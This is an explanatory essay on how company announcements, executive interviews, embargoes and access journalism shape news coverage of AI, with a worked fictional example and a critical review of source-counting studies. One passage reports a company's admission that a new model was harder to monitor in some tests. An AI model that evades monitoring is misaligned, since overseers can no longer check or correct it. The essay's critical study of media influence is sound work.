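# How Prominent Executives and Paid Promotion Shape News Coverage of AI

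## How a company's claim about AI becomes news

Much of the news coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) begins with the companies that build it. They announce products and buy publicity, and their chief executives give interviews and make forecasts. Remarks by the leaders of the best-known companies, such as OpenAI (maker of the chatbot ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of its rival, Claude), can make headlines on their own. Some critics think this has made the coverage too friendly to the industry, while many people in the industry complain that journalists dwell on danger.

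People who work in public relations (PR) sort publicity by who controls it. Earned media is coverage an outlet chooses to give. Paid media is coverage or space a company buys, such as advertisements and sponsored articles, which imitate the outlet's own journalism. Owned media is the company's own channels, such as its website and social media accounts. Earned media is the most prized because readers assume that a journalist chose the story and checked it. It is also cheap. Media Helping Media, a training site for journalists, warns them that a well-placed press release can bring a company publicity that would be very expensive to buy as advertising.

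### From announcement to story

Tellmere, an imaginary company, sells software to call centres. It has built an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and wants to announce that the agent settles 90 percent of customer complaints without human help. The figure comes from a trial with 2,000 complaints. Tellmere's engineers left out complaints about refunds, and they counted a complaint as settled if the customer did not write again within a day.

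Tellmere's communications staff write a press release, an account written for journalists to use, and put those two conditions in a footnote. Executives and lawyers decide what stays in. At this point only the company can check the number, because only its engineers have the records. Editors at news outlets then decide whether to cover it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat that decision as something software can learn to predict. They collected 72,000 press releases and data on whether outlets such as the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times picked them up.

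A week before the launch, Tellmere invites eight reporters of its choosing to a briefing under embargo, which means they get the information early and promise not to publish before a set time. Reporters have their own reasons to accept. Science journalists took up embargoes in the 1920s partly because nobody could beat them to a story while they were still working on it, according to Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*. A journalist writing for KSUT (2016), an American public radio station, valued the extra day or two to sort out a complex subject. The week before publication is also the best time to check the company's claim. A reporter can ask for the trial records, ring a call centre that has used the agent, or show the footnote to an independent researcher, provided the embargo allows outside calls.

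Tellmere also gives one newspaper an exclusive interview with its chief executive. A company can combine an exclusive with embargoes. One publicist told Mediabistro, a site for media workers, about giving a business publication the exclusive on a story and offering embargoes to others. The reporter chooses the questions for the interview. Tellmere's chief executive predicts that within three years most call centres will run without people. Nobody can check that forecast at the time of the interview, but the reporter can ask what it is based on and remind readers that the chief executive sells the product.

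Then the embargo lifts and the newspaper publishes. The launch is the story's news peg, the event that gives an outlet a reason to publish now. The reporter and the editor choose a frame, the angle that shows readers what the issue is about and what matters in it. Tellmere's launch could make a story about one firm overtaking its rivals, workers losing their jobs, or customers who cannot reach a human being. The reporter also decides who has standing, meaning who speaks in the story with their own view instead of only being described. If the story quotes the chief executive but mentions the call-centre staff only as a number of jobs, the staff have no standing. The chief executive is an industry source, a person quoted in a news story who works for a company that makes or sells the technology.

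Whether a story presents AI as mainly beneficial, mainly harmful or neither doesn't necessarily depend on whom it quotes. A story that quotes only executives can still be gloomy if they forecast mass unemployment.

Within hours a dozen websites publish their own versions, based on the newspaper's story, the release, or wire copy, the reports that news agencies such as Reuters send to subscribing outlets. Few of the writers have time to call an independent researcher. By now the footnote has disappeared, and the claim looks as if somebody has already checked it. Finally, the chief executive posts the newspaper's headline on social media, which puts Tellmere's claim back on an owned channel with the newspaper's name attached. Readers can object in the replies. Other journalists may see the post and start the process again, since many of them look for topics on social media, according to the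 research review in *Limited corporate influence on social media news*.

When this happens with many products at once, the result is hype, which combines language that raises expectations of a technology very high with growing media attention to it. Disappointment often follows, but Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) argue in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* that hype has real effects in the meantime, because people allocate money and staff based on their expectations.

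OpenAI's launch of its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 went much the same way. The day before, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked readers in an interview with Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then told reporters in a briefing that Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman closed with a slogan about the AGI era. Axios used it in the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and Fox Business used a version of it in the headline of *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

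The Axios reporter warned in a "reality check" that nobody yet knew whether Astra could do such advanced work without critical errors, and reported OpenAI's admission that the model was harder to monitor in some tests. But all three people quoted in the same-day story worked for OpenAI, and few outsiders had tried the model.

### Why reporters turn to executives

Executives control the product and the information about it, since on launch day the test results, training methods and release plans are all inside the company. So in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*, Albergotti (2025) could at first report little beyond Altman's description of GPT-5 as the best model in the world in areas such as coding and writing.

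Executives are also quotable. A chief executive asked when AI will replace call-centre staff may simply give a year, while a university researcher will add conditions. Editors expect famous names to draw clicks, and many newsrooms have cut back the specialist desks whose reporters could judge a technical claim for themselves. CNTI's *AI literacy & communication* (2025), a review by a research centre on news and technology, reports that journalists covering AI may rely too heavily on sources with a financial interest and may lack the expertise to verify what they hear, and so may adopt those sources' framing. The reviewers found that the two dozen studies behind this part of their work were rarely conclusive.

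Journalists also have good reason to quote executives. Executives decide what a company builds and when it goes on sale, so their plans are news. When Altman told Axios that progress on safety would from now on set OpenAI's pace, he had the power to make that happen. Executives' beliefs are news as well, even when they are mistaken, because the public has an interest in knowing if the head of a company thinks its product could put millions out of work. An accurate quotation is good evidence of what an executive believes or intends, but much weaker evidence that the technology will do what the executive expects.

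Sometimes the executive is almost the only person who can tell the public what happened. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), a Bloomberg report that Fortune also carried, relayed Altman's disclosure about the company's discussions with the Trump administration. Altman did not say what the changes were, so readers of both outlets had no means of judging them.

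Access journalism is reporting that depends on a powerful person's willingness to give interviews. This dependence may discourage reporters from asking hard questions. They know without being told that if they annoy a company, it may give the next briefing to a rival reporter.

The best documented case of access terms changing news coverage comes from outside the AI industry. Scientific American obtained internal papers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In early 2014, the FDA's press office invited ten reporters from leading outlets to a briefing on an advertising campaign, under a "close-hold" embargo that forbade them to seek outside comment before publication. The planning document called the briefing an opportunity "to shape the news stories". Of the resulting stories, only those from NPR and CNN included any reaction from outside the agency, and CNN added its reaction in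 an update. That April, when officials suspected a reporter of contacting an outsider about new rules on e-cigarettes, one official threatened to exclude offenders from future briefings. In reply, a reporter stressed having "consistently played by the rules". The case involves only one government agency and doesn't prove that AI companies impose the same terms.

Reporters describe less formal practices at technology companies. A writer at the newsletter Platformer found an on-the-record dinner with Altman after the GPT-5 launch remarkable, because such companies typically make their chief executives available off the record, if at all. In the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a technology reporter conceded that reporters, including the writer, had not pushed hard enough against this secrecy. Some outlets do resist it. The Verge's *Ethics Statement* bars the technology site's reporters from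 letting the people they cover preview questions or stories, and puts company spokespeople on the record unless the reporter agrees otherwise. Its editor, Nilay Patel, told Press Gazette that requests to speak "on background", which lets reporters use information without naming its source, had escalated "to the point of absurdity".

Lack of access also changes who reporters treat as a source. CNTI gives the example of reporters in Ghana who could not reach Silicon Valley executives and instead covered the hidden labour of content moderation through the workers, labour advocates and leaked documents.

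### How researchers measure coverage

Researchers can count only what appears in a story, not the questions a reporter decided not to ask. To do this they use content analysis, in which people or software sort a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results. The researchers choose the outlets, the period and the search words. They write a codebook that defines each category and explains how to handle doubtful cases, such as a professor who advises an AI company and might count as an industry source. Coders then go through the articles and record the peg, the speakers, the tone or whatever else the study is about.

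Researchers' early choices can decide what a study of AI news finds. A search for "artificial intelligence" returns different articles from one that also includes "robots" and "algorithms". CNTI lists keywords, time periods and measures of tone among the likely reasons studies of AI news disagree.

Two careful people may also read the same article differently, so researchers have at least two coders sort some of the articles separately and then compare the results. Suppose that they label 100 articles "favourable" or "not favourable" and give the same label to 85. That sounds good, but if both of them call most articles favourable, they will often match by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

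κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of articles on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If one coder called 80% of the articles favourable and the other 75%, Pₑ is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.65. With a Pₒ of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, also works with more than two coders. Researchers commonly want an alpha of 0.8 and distrust results below about 0.67. When software sorts the articles, researchers compare its labels with human ones. A high score means that the coders applied the rules alike, even if the rules are poor.

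### Ready-made news in Britain, 2006

Industry products and announcements prompted nearly 60 percent of the AI articles in a 2018 British study, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, a Cardiff University study by Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), examined how much British news on all subjects came from ready-made material. It covered two weeks of domestic news from the spring of 2006, with 2,207 items from the Guardian, the Times, the Independent, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 from television and radio. The researchers searched for press releases, agency copy and earlier reports in other media that matched each item, then judged how much of the item came from them.

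| Share of items (%) | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or mainly from PR material | 19 | 17 |
| Wholly or mainly from PR, agencies or other media | 60 | 34 |
| No ready-made material found | 12 | 18 |

The 60 percent figure combines press releases with the work of the Press Association, the main British news agency, whose reporters are journalists. For the influence of PR alone, 19 percent is the safer figure, though it is probably too low because the team counted only PR that it could trace. The two sources also overlap. Of 259 stories that seemed to consist entirely of PR material, 47 percent closely matched agency copy, which suggests that many releases reached the papers through the agency. Newspapers credited agencies directly in only 1 percent of stories.

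The stories showed little sign of checking. Half of the newspaper stories that relied on one main source included no other information or view, and only 19 percent included any in depth, compared with 42 percent of such broadcast stories. The team also examined 112 newspaper articles based on specific factual claims and found no corroboration in 70 percent of them. Reporters may have checked claims without mentioning it, so these figures measure only visible checking. The article also gives no figure for agreement between coders, which matters because classifying a story as "mainly" or "partly" PR takes judgement.

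The Cardiff team blamed workload more than laziness. In their longer project report, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues found that the average issue of six national papers had grown from 14.6 pages of editorial matter in 1985 to 41 in 2006, while the number of journalists had stayed fairly level. They estimated that the amount of copy per journalist had roughly tripled, but the staff figures came from company accounts that were incomplete and sometimes covered several titles. Under that pressure, a press release works as what the communication scholar Oscar Gandy called an "information subsidy," in which the sender pays part of the cost of producing the news.

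Organizations with more money can afford to produce more PR material. Businesses supplied 38 percent of the PR material that the team traced in newspapers, while charities and campaign groups supplied 11 percent. The sample left out the papers' business sections, where a launch like Tellmere's would often appear.

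## Who is quoted in AI news: the 2018 British study and its successors

Researchers who study whose voices appear in AI news often start from *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a short study published in December 2018 by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford. *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets.

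The industry products and announcements behind nearly 60 percent of the articles varied widely. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the Reuters Institute's press release about the study, lists examples ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. The outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, buyouts, investments and conferences.

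Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, more than any other group, and most of these people were chief executives or other senior managers. Academics made up 17 percent. Government sources made up five or six percent, about a sixth of industry's share. Twelve percent of the articles referred to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and co-founded OpenAI. This figure counts references to Musk, so it doesn't show how often he was quoted.

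The researchers also found that outlets often portrayed AI as a good solution to problems as different as cancer and coffee delivery, and that journalists rarely asked whether it was the best one. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets stressed ethical issues such as discrimination and privacy.

The title claims more than the 33 percent alone supports, since two thirds of the sources came from outside industry. The news pegs are better evidence for it. If companies' products and announcements prompt most of the stories, then companies largely decide when AI is in the news, even if most of the people quoted are from outside industry.

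### What the 33 percent counts

The study's best-known figure is that industry accounted for 33 percent of sources, but the press release wrongly says that a third of *articles* relied on industry sources. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) restated the result as 33 percent of "unique sources", and the summary of the original factsheet also refers to sources. The press release itself puts industry at nearly twice the level of academia, which fits the shares of sources, 33 percent for industry and 17 percent for academia.

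The difference can be large. Suppose ten newspapers cover the launch of Tellmere's call-centre agent. Each quotes Tellmere's chief executive, a professor and a trade union official, but no two quote the same professor or official. Industry supplies a third of the sources in each article, but the same chief executive appears in all ten.

It is also unclear what "unique" means, because Brennen and colleagues don't define it when they restate the figure. If each person counts once per article, industry's share in the Tellmere example is still a third. If each person counts once in the whole sample, the chief executive is one source out of 21, and industry's share drops to about 5 percent. The second method would hide how often reporters quote the same executive.

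### Academics who also work for companies

Readers may take a professor in a news story for an independent voice. Brennen and colleagues studied which academics reporters turn to and what ties those academics have to industry. They searched Google Scholar, a search engine that counts citations of academic work, for people who listed AI or a related field as their specialty and had a university email address. They kept the 150 most cited in the United States and 149 in Britain, leaving out Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954. They then counted the articles published in 34 British and 80 American outlets from September 1980 to September 2019 that mentioned each person along with AI.

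Academics counted as affiliated with industry if a for-profit company clearly employed them, but not if they were only involved in a small start-up. Sixteen percent of the academics met this test, but they received 64.8 percent of the news mentions. Their standing among other researchers doesn't explain this share of mentions, since they had only 18.3 percent of the citations. In Britain, 20 academics with company jobs received 56.6 percent of the mentions, and in the United States, 29 received 71.9 percent.

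On a simple average, that is about 8 times as many mentions per person as other academics in Britain and 11 times as many in the United States. The researchers also built a statistical model that adjusted for citations, gender, field and length of career. It gave larger gaps, about 35 times in Britain and 21 times in the United States, but they warned that these estimates were very uncertain. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 11 to 108 times for Britain and 9 to 48 for the United States, so the direction of the gap is clear but its size within those ranges is not.

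The ten most mentioned academics accounted for 77 percent of all mentions in Britain and 70 percent in the United States, while more than half of the academics were never mentioned. Women made up 6 percent of the academics and received 6.7 percent of the mentions.

Interviews with 17 British technology journalists help explain this. Finding a new source takes time, and that person may not say anything usable, so reporters on a deadline go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. One journalist admitted that reporters stick with a good speaker "for maybe too long". Some also reuse quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles, so one appearance leads to several more.

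It is harder to say whether a company job *causes* the attention. Large companies have PR staff who promote their researchers, and one journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. But companies also hire academics who are already famous, as Brennen and colleagues acknowledge. Their method makes these explanations hard to separate because they recorded each academic's employer in 2019 but counted mentions going back to 1980. A professor whom reporters had quoted for twenty years before joining Google would count as an industry academic for the whole period.

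The email rule also let in people few readers would think of as academics. The researchers give the example of Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014. He had a university address on Google Scholar.

Nobody knows how many of the academics in the 2018 sample also worked for companies. If 57 percent did, counting them as industry sources would raise industry's share from 33 percent to about 43 percent. But the 57 percent figure comes from the 2019 study, which covers only the most cited academics and counts every mention of them, including those that don't quote them.

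### Speaking and being named

The next large count, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker's *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), sampled one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The British papers were the Guardian and the Sun, and the American papers were the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. The sample runs from November 14, 2020, to November 17, 2022, ending about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After the team dropped articles that mentioned AI only in passing, 1,588 remained.

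Eleven coders marked every frame they found in an article and recorded who had put it forward, so an executive who said that AI would help doctors and also create jobs would count twice. The coders agreed fairly well about who was speaking, scoring 0.72 on a variant of kappa.

The journalists who wrote the articles supplied 62.6 percent of the 6,841 frames. Economic actors, the team's term for speakers from business, supplied 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Counts of sources normally exclude the article's writer, so a closer comparison with the 2018 study leaves out the journalists' frames. Economic actors then account for 916 of the remaining 2,561 frames, or about 36 percent, which is close to the 33 percent in the 2018 study. Scientists account for 31 percent and politicians 9 percent. Most of the rest came from experts outside science, interest groups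 and ordinary citizens.

Based on the 2018 study, Zai and colleagues had predicted that business would dominate and scientists would feature much less, but scientists were nearly level with business. "Economic actors" may also be a broader group than the earlier study's industry sources, since it could include an executive at a bank that merely uses AI.

When the team ran the same articles through software, politicians came out on top instead, with 32.8 percent, followed by scientists with 20.8 percent, economic actors with 18.6 percent and journalists with 14.6 percent. The software looked for names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, so it would count Angela Merkel in "Angela Merkel visited the laboratory" even though the sentence doesn't quote her. It also missed most of the journalists, because reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles.

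This matters for the largest of the later studies, which relied on similar software. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) analysed 3,560 articles from 13 popular online outlets, published between July 2023 and February 2024. Fifteen of the 20 most frequent names were those of large technology companies, their products or their leaders. ChatGPT came first with 2,922 mentions, followed by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The only public institution on the list was Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which was drawing up rules on the use of AI in the 2024 elections.

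Hernandes and Corsi's list of 20 names shows that Brazilian coverage was mostly about a small number of American companies. The list can't show that industry-related sources dominate the coverage, as they conclude, because only two of the names belong to people, Sam Altman (1,070 mentions) and Elon Musk (798), and the software didn't check whether either of them was speaking.

### Two American newspapers

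The highest figure for industry sources comes from a study of the New York Times. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat 2024) examined a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest included people from government, universities and campaign groups. *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's summary of the full report, gives the share from civil society organizations as 6 percent. The newspaper covered Musk and Altman more often than any other individuals.

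Neither the article nor the summary gives the sample size or explains how Barakat classified people with more than one job. A few long stories about OpenAI could shift the result by several points in a sample of 30 articles but would hardly matter in a sample of 300. There were also many disputes among the companies during those three months. Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February, for instance, and coverage of that lawsuit would naturally feature technology executives.

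In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) examined how the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal covered generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Their subtitle lists quoted sources among the things they analysed, but their abstract gives no share for industry sources, so it can't be used to check Barakat's 67 percent. The abstract does report that the two newspapers discussed effects on society and the economy more than any others, and that they placed responsibility for ethical problems on society more often than on individuals.

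### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Sample | Period | Unit counted | Result for industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Six British outlets | Eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% |
| Brennen and colleagues | 299 highly cited academics, in 114 British and US outlets | 1980–2019 | News mentions | 64.8% went to academics with company jobs |
| Zai and colleagues, human coders | 1,588 articles, eight papers in four countries | Nov 2020–Nov 2022 | Frames, by speaker | 13.4%, or 36% without journalists |
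| Zai and colleagues, software | Same articles | Same period | Names used as grammatical subjects | 18.6%, or 22% without journalists |
| Hernandes and Corsi | 3,560 articles, 13 Brazilian outlets | July 2023–Feb 2024 | Names | 15 of the 20 most frequent |
| Barakat | New York Times, number of articles not given | Jan–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% |
| Lee and Park | New York Times and Wall Street Journal | Not given in abstract | Quoted sources | No share in abstract |

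The most comparable figures are the 33 percent from Britain and the 36 percent from the four countries. Both cover several outlets and exclude the articles' own authors, but one is a share of people and the other a share of statements, and the studies define business differently. Together they suggest that in the years before ChatGPT, business supplied roughly a third of the outside voices in AI news, making it the largest single group but not a majority.

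Barakat's 67 percent and the British study's 33 percent both count people, but they don't establish that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because the first comes from one American newspaper, the New York Times, and the second from six British outlets. The leading AI companies are American, and the Times has reporters who cover them full time, which may have raised industry's share. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may also have raised it by turning AI from a research subject into a consumer business. Separating these explanations would require applying one codebook to the same newspaper before and after the release.

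The academic study and the Brazilian list cover other questions. The 64.8 percent is a share of mentions among academics only, so a headline that put it next to Barakat's 67 percent would make two unrelated numbers seem to confirm each other.

### Insiders as experts, outsiders as sceptics

Barakat also read the articles to see how reporters introduced the people they quoted. The New York Times usually turned to people in the industry for expert comment on what a technology could do. It quoted people from universities and campaign groups less often, and typically presented them as sceptics or contrarians, regardless of what they had said. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert".

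If the pattern is real, it could influence readers even when a story quotes equal numbers of insiders and outsiders. For example, a report might say that Tellmere's head of engineering "explains" how the call-centre agent works, and that a computer scientist "warns" that it may fail on unusual complaints. Readers may take the engineer's account as information and the scientist's as opinion, although the scientist may know just as much about such systems and has no shares in Tellmere.

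Barakat's examples can be read in other ways, though. "Outside" often means that a person has no stake in the company, which is a reason to trust them more. Reporters are supposed to find such people. And if a professor doubts a company's claim, calling the professor a sceptic is accurate.

In one passage Barakat quotes, "civil society groups and academics" warn that competition with China could weaken efforts to regulate AI. Barakat fairly objects that the newspaper doesn't name these outsiders and presents only their worries. But the same sentence includes an accusation that technology leaders are exploiting anti-China feeling in Washington, so the newspaper isn't treating those leaders as neutral experts.

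In another example, Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had studied antisemitic posts on the platform, and the court dismissed the case. The newspaper quoted the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, on the right to do such research, then moved on to Musk's other lawsuits. Barakat would have preferred it to discuss the growing limits on researchers' access to data. This example shows Musk crowding out a subject that deserved space, but it doesn't show the newspaper presenting him as an expert, or even favourably.

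Barakat gives no count of how often reporters used each label, so readers cannot tell whether the examples are typical. A follow-up study could measure this with two groups of coders. One group would see only the quotations, with names and job titles removed, and mark which ones criticize the technology. The other would record how the reporter introduced each speaker. If reporters presented outsiders as critics even when the first group saw no criticism, Barakat would be right. Barakat's employer, The Maybe, a firm that works on the politics of technology, wants newsrooms to quote a wider range of people. This makes an independent count more useful, though it is no reason to dismiss the finding.

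### Does being quoted mean shaping the story?

Several of these researchers count industry voices and then go on to say that industry influences the coverage. Barakat says so directly. Others have gone further when reporting the results. Journalism.co.uk, a news site for journalists, headlined its report of the 2018 study *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*. But a company may also appear in the news because reporters are investigating it.

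Suppose a reporter looks into Tellmere's claim that it settles 90 percent of complaints and discovers that the trial left out refunds. Before publishing, the reporter asks the company to respond, as good practice requires. The story quotes the chief executive, the head of engineering, a spokesperson and one angry customer. Three of its four sources come from industry, even though Tellmere would much rather the story had not run.

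In response to this objection, Hernandes and Corsi accept that journalists should scrutinize powerful companies and that this could justify some of the mentions, but they argue that a large share of the coverage simply repeated the companies' agenda, such as product announcements. Their figures give some support to both sides. They assigned 632 articles to a topic covering new products and guides to using them. Another 143 were about Altman's removal and return as head of OpenAI in November 2023, which the company would not have planned as publicity.

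They also found four days with unusually heavy coverage. On the busiest, July 13, 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard in Brazil, and 19 of that day's 53 articles were about the launch. A jump in the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia caused another peak. But on the other two days the main story was the electoral court's new rules for AI, so a public body could also set the agenda.

Barakat's figures suggest that the New York Times quotes technology executives as well as writing about them, so the industry has standing in its coverage. Industry makes up 67 percent of the people quoted, slightly more than its 61 percent of all the people mentioned. If reporters mostly wrote about executives without letting them speak, its share would be smaller among the people quoted. Civil society's share also rises, from 3.5 percent of the people mentioned to 6 percent of those quoted. Very few campaigners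 appeared in stories, but those who did seem to have had a good chance of being quoted.

Points of view may enter the news more through journalists' own words than through quotations. In the four-country study, journalists put forward more than six out of ten frames in their own voice. Many of the frames could be either for or against AI, and journalists used these favourably 78 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for economic actors, 77 percent for scientists, and 61 percent for interest groups, citizens and experts outside science combined. Replacing an executive with a campaigner would therefore tend to make the quotations more critical but leave most of the article unchanged.

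That could mean journalists are more independent of their sources than critics think. It could also mean they are less independent, because if a reporter rewrites a company's press release without naming it, coders would credit the claim to the journalist. Some of the reporters Brennen and colleagues interviewed said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others strongly denied it. Researchers could test this by matching AI articles against the releases that companies sent out that week, as the Cardiff team did for British news in 2006.

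The best evidence so far that companies shape AI news is that nearly 60 percent of the British articles were about their products and announcements, and that journalists seldom questioned whether AI was the right solution. These findings are more direct evidence of influence than a count of quotations, because they concern who chooses the subject and what reporters do with it. But choosing the subject doesn't guarantee a company good press. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen, 2026) found that elite American news outlets tend to write about AI cautiously.

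## Is AI coverage too favourable or too negative?

Nielsen says many computer scientists and technologists complain in private that news about AI is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Academic researchers have mostly found the opposite. Nielsen cites a Canadian team who concluded that "tech news tends to be techno-optimistic", and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms.

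Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen's study of elite American newspapers is useful for judging this dispute because it recorded both the tone of each article and who spoke in it.

### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles that discussed AI in the headline or first paragraph, published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 1, 2021, and June 30, 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, such as the benefits and costs mentioned, the people cited, and whether the article dealt with the past, present or future. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha generally above 0.80. The sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it excludes the newspapers' coverage of the boom that followed.

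The team counted coverage as hype only if it used extravagant language, such as superlatives and talk of revolutions, and the number of articles was growing. Even a subject that gets 50 articles a year can qualify if it used to get far fewer, so the team proposed the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the subject also takes up a large part of the news. Their definition covers only enthusiasm, so the coders would not have counted a column warning that AI would soon be powerful enough to wipe out humanity, even though that is an enormous claim for the technology. Some critics use the term "criti-hype" for a related habit, criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its own technology. Few articles in the sample mentioned human extinction, so leaving out such warnings probably made little difference to the results.

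By this definition, AI was not in a hype phase. The number of AI articles in the three newspapers had peaked in 2019 and then fallen, though it was still well above the level of the early 2010s. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, meaning language about AI falling short of its promises. Hype often took up only a sentence or two and came from people developing the product. Disappointment was more common than hype and sometimes ran through a whole article, as in a New York Times piece on the failed "grand visions" for IBM's Watson system.

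The most common criticism was that AI had shortcomings, which 53 percent of the articles mentioned, while 57 percent mentioned AI working well. Some did both, for instance by praising one system and faulting another. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, and a fifth raised surveillance or privacy. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses.

Vicsek and colleagues call this coverage cautious, but it wasn't hostile. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37 percent. The balance depended heavily on the newspaper:

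| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits (%) | Mainly costs (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58 | 27 | 15 |
| New York Times | 60 | 38 | 43 | 18 |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| All three | 208 | 46 | 37 | 17 |

The Wall Street Journal, which writes for business readers, accounted for nearly half the articles and most of the optimism. Without it, costs would lead benefits by 46 percent to 34. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 percent to 40. The overall figure therefore reflects the number of articles the Journal published as much as American newspapers' general attitude toward AI.

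### When only the developers speak

The tone varied most with whom reporters cited. In 52 articles, they cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, either employees of the company selling it or university researchers describing their own systems. Of these articles, 71 percent stressed benefits and 21 percent stressed costs. Of the 115 articles that cited people with a stake alongside others, 46 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of the 41 articles that cited only outsiders or nobody.

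Calling an outsider may make a story more critical, but the subject of a story also affects both its tone and its sources. A reporter covering a new translation tool will call the people who built it, while a reporter covering a hiring program that rejects women will call the women and their lawyers. The group without developers probably also includes opinion columns, whose writers can criticize without citing anyone. It would be fairer to compare different newspapers' reports of the same announcement, some with outside sources and some without.

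Articles that cited only people with a stake in AI, such as its developers, sometimes still stressed its drawbacks. Vicsek and colleagues found that in these cases the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. This happened in 38 percent of the articles citing only people with a stake in the New York Times and 7 percent in the Wall Street Journal. These percentages are shaky, since the three newspapers published only 52 such articles between them.

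Articles that cited politicians or officials were much more critical, with 63 percent stressing costs. So were those that cited former employees of technology companies, at 56 percent. Activists appeared in only eight articles, and seven of those stressed costs.

The present was the main focus of 90 percent of the articles. But 41 percent also compared the present with the future, and the great majority of those expected AI to improve in at least some respects. Articles that cited only people with a stake were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that cited no such people. Developers' influence may therefore be greatest on forecasts, which reporters can't check at the time.

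### Two reviews of earlier research

Benefits had only a modest lead in these three newspapers, while Brause and colleagues found that most earlier studies described coverage as largely positive. But the 30 studies they reviewed used different categories, so the number that found positive coverage doesn't show how positive it was. Most of the studies also predate the boom in generative AI.

In a more recent review with more research from after ChatGPT's release, *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) examined 55 journal articles published from 2020 to early 2025. The review again found that coverage was mostly positive and concerned with economics, but that it had become more critical as more people used the technology. Studies of ChatGPT's first months found sensationalism in British coverage and distrust in Spanish coverage.

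The two reviews do not independently confirm each other, since they could include many of the same studies. Of the 55 articles Sanguinetti reviewed, 23 looked only at English-language media, particularly a few famous newspapers such as the New York Times and the Guardian. Several of the studies in Sanguinetti's review describe coverage as speculation about the future, but Vicsek and colleagues found that the three American newspapers wrote mainly about products that already existed.

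### Coverage after ChatGPT

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their work, they too found that journalists had not simply hyped AI. All three newspapers covered struggles over the technology among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

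Magalhães and Smit also found a recurring idea they call "open-ended technological inevitability". Journalists wrote as if AI was bound to transform society, even though nobody knew whether the results would be good. Magalhães argues that this helped the big technology companies, and that newspapers arguably should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and introduce AI. If Magalhães is right, the tone of an article isn't enough to show whether it helps these companies. An article that says Tellmere's agent will destroy thousands of jobs is negative, but if it treats the agent's arrival as certain, it also supports Tellmere's sales pitch, because a call-centre manager who reads it may conclude that they will have to buy the agent sooner or later.

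This is an interpretation of recurring themes, so it doesn't measure what share of articles treated AI as inevitable. A statement that AI is inevitable also isn't necessarily biased towards the industry. Companies have the power to put AI into products that people already use, as Magalhães concedes, and a reporter who says so may be correct.

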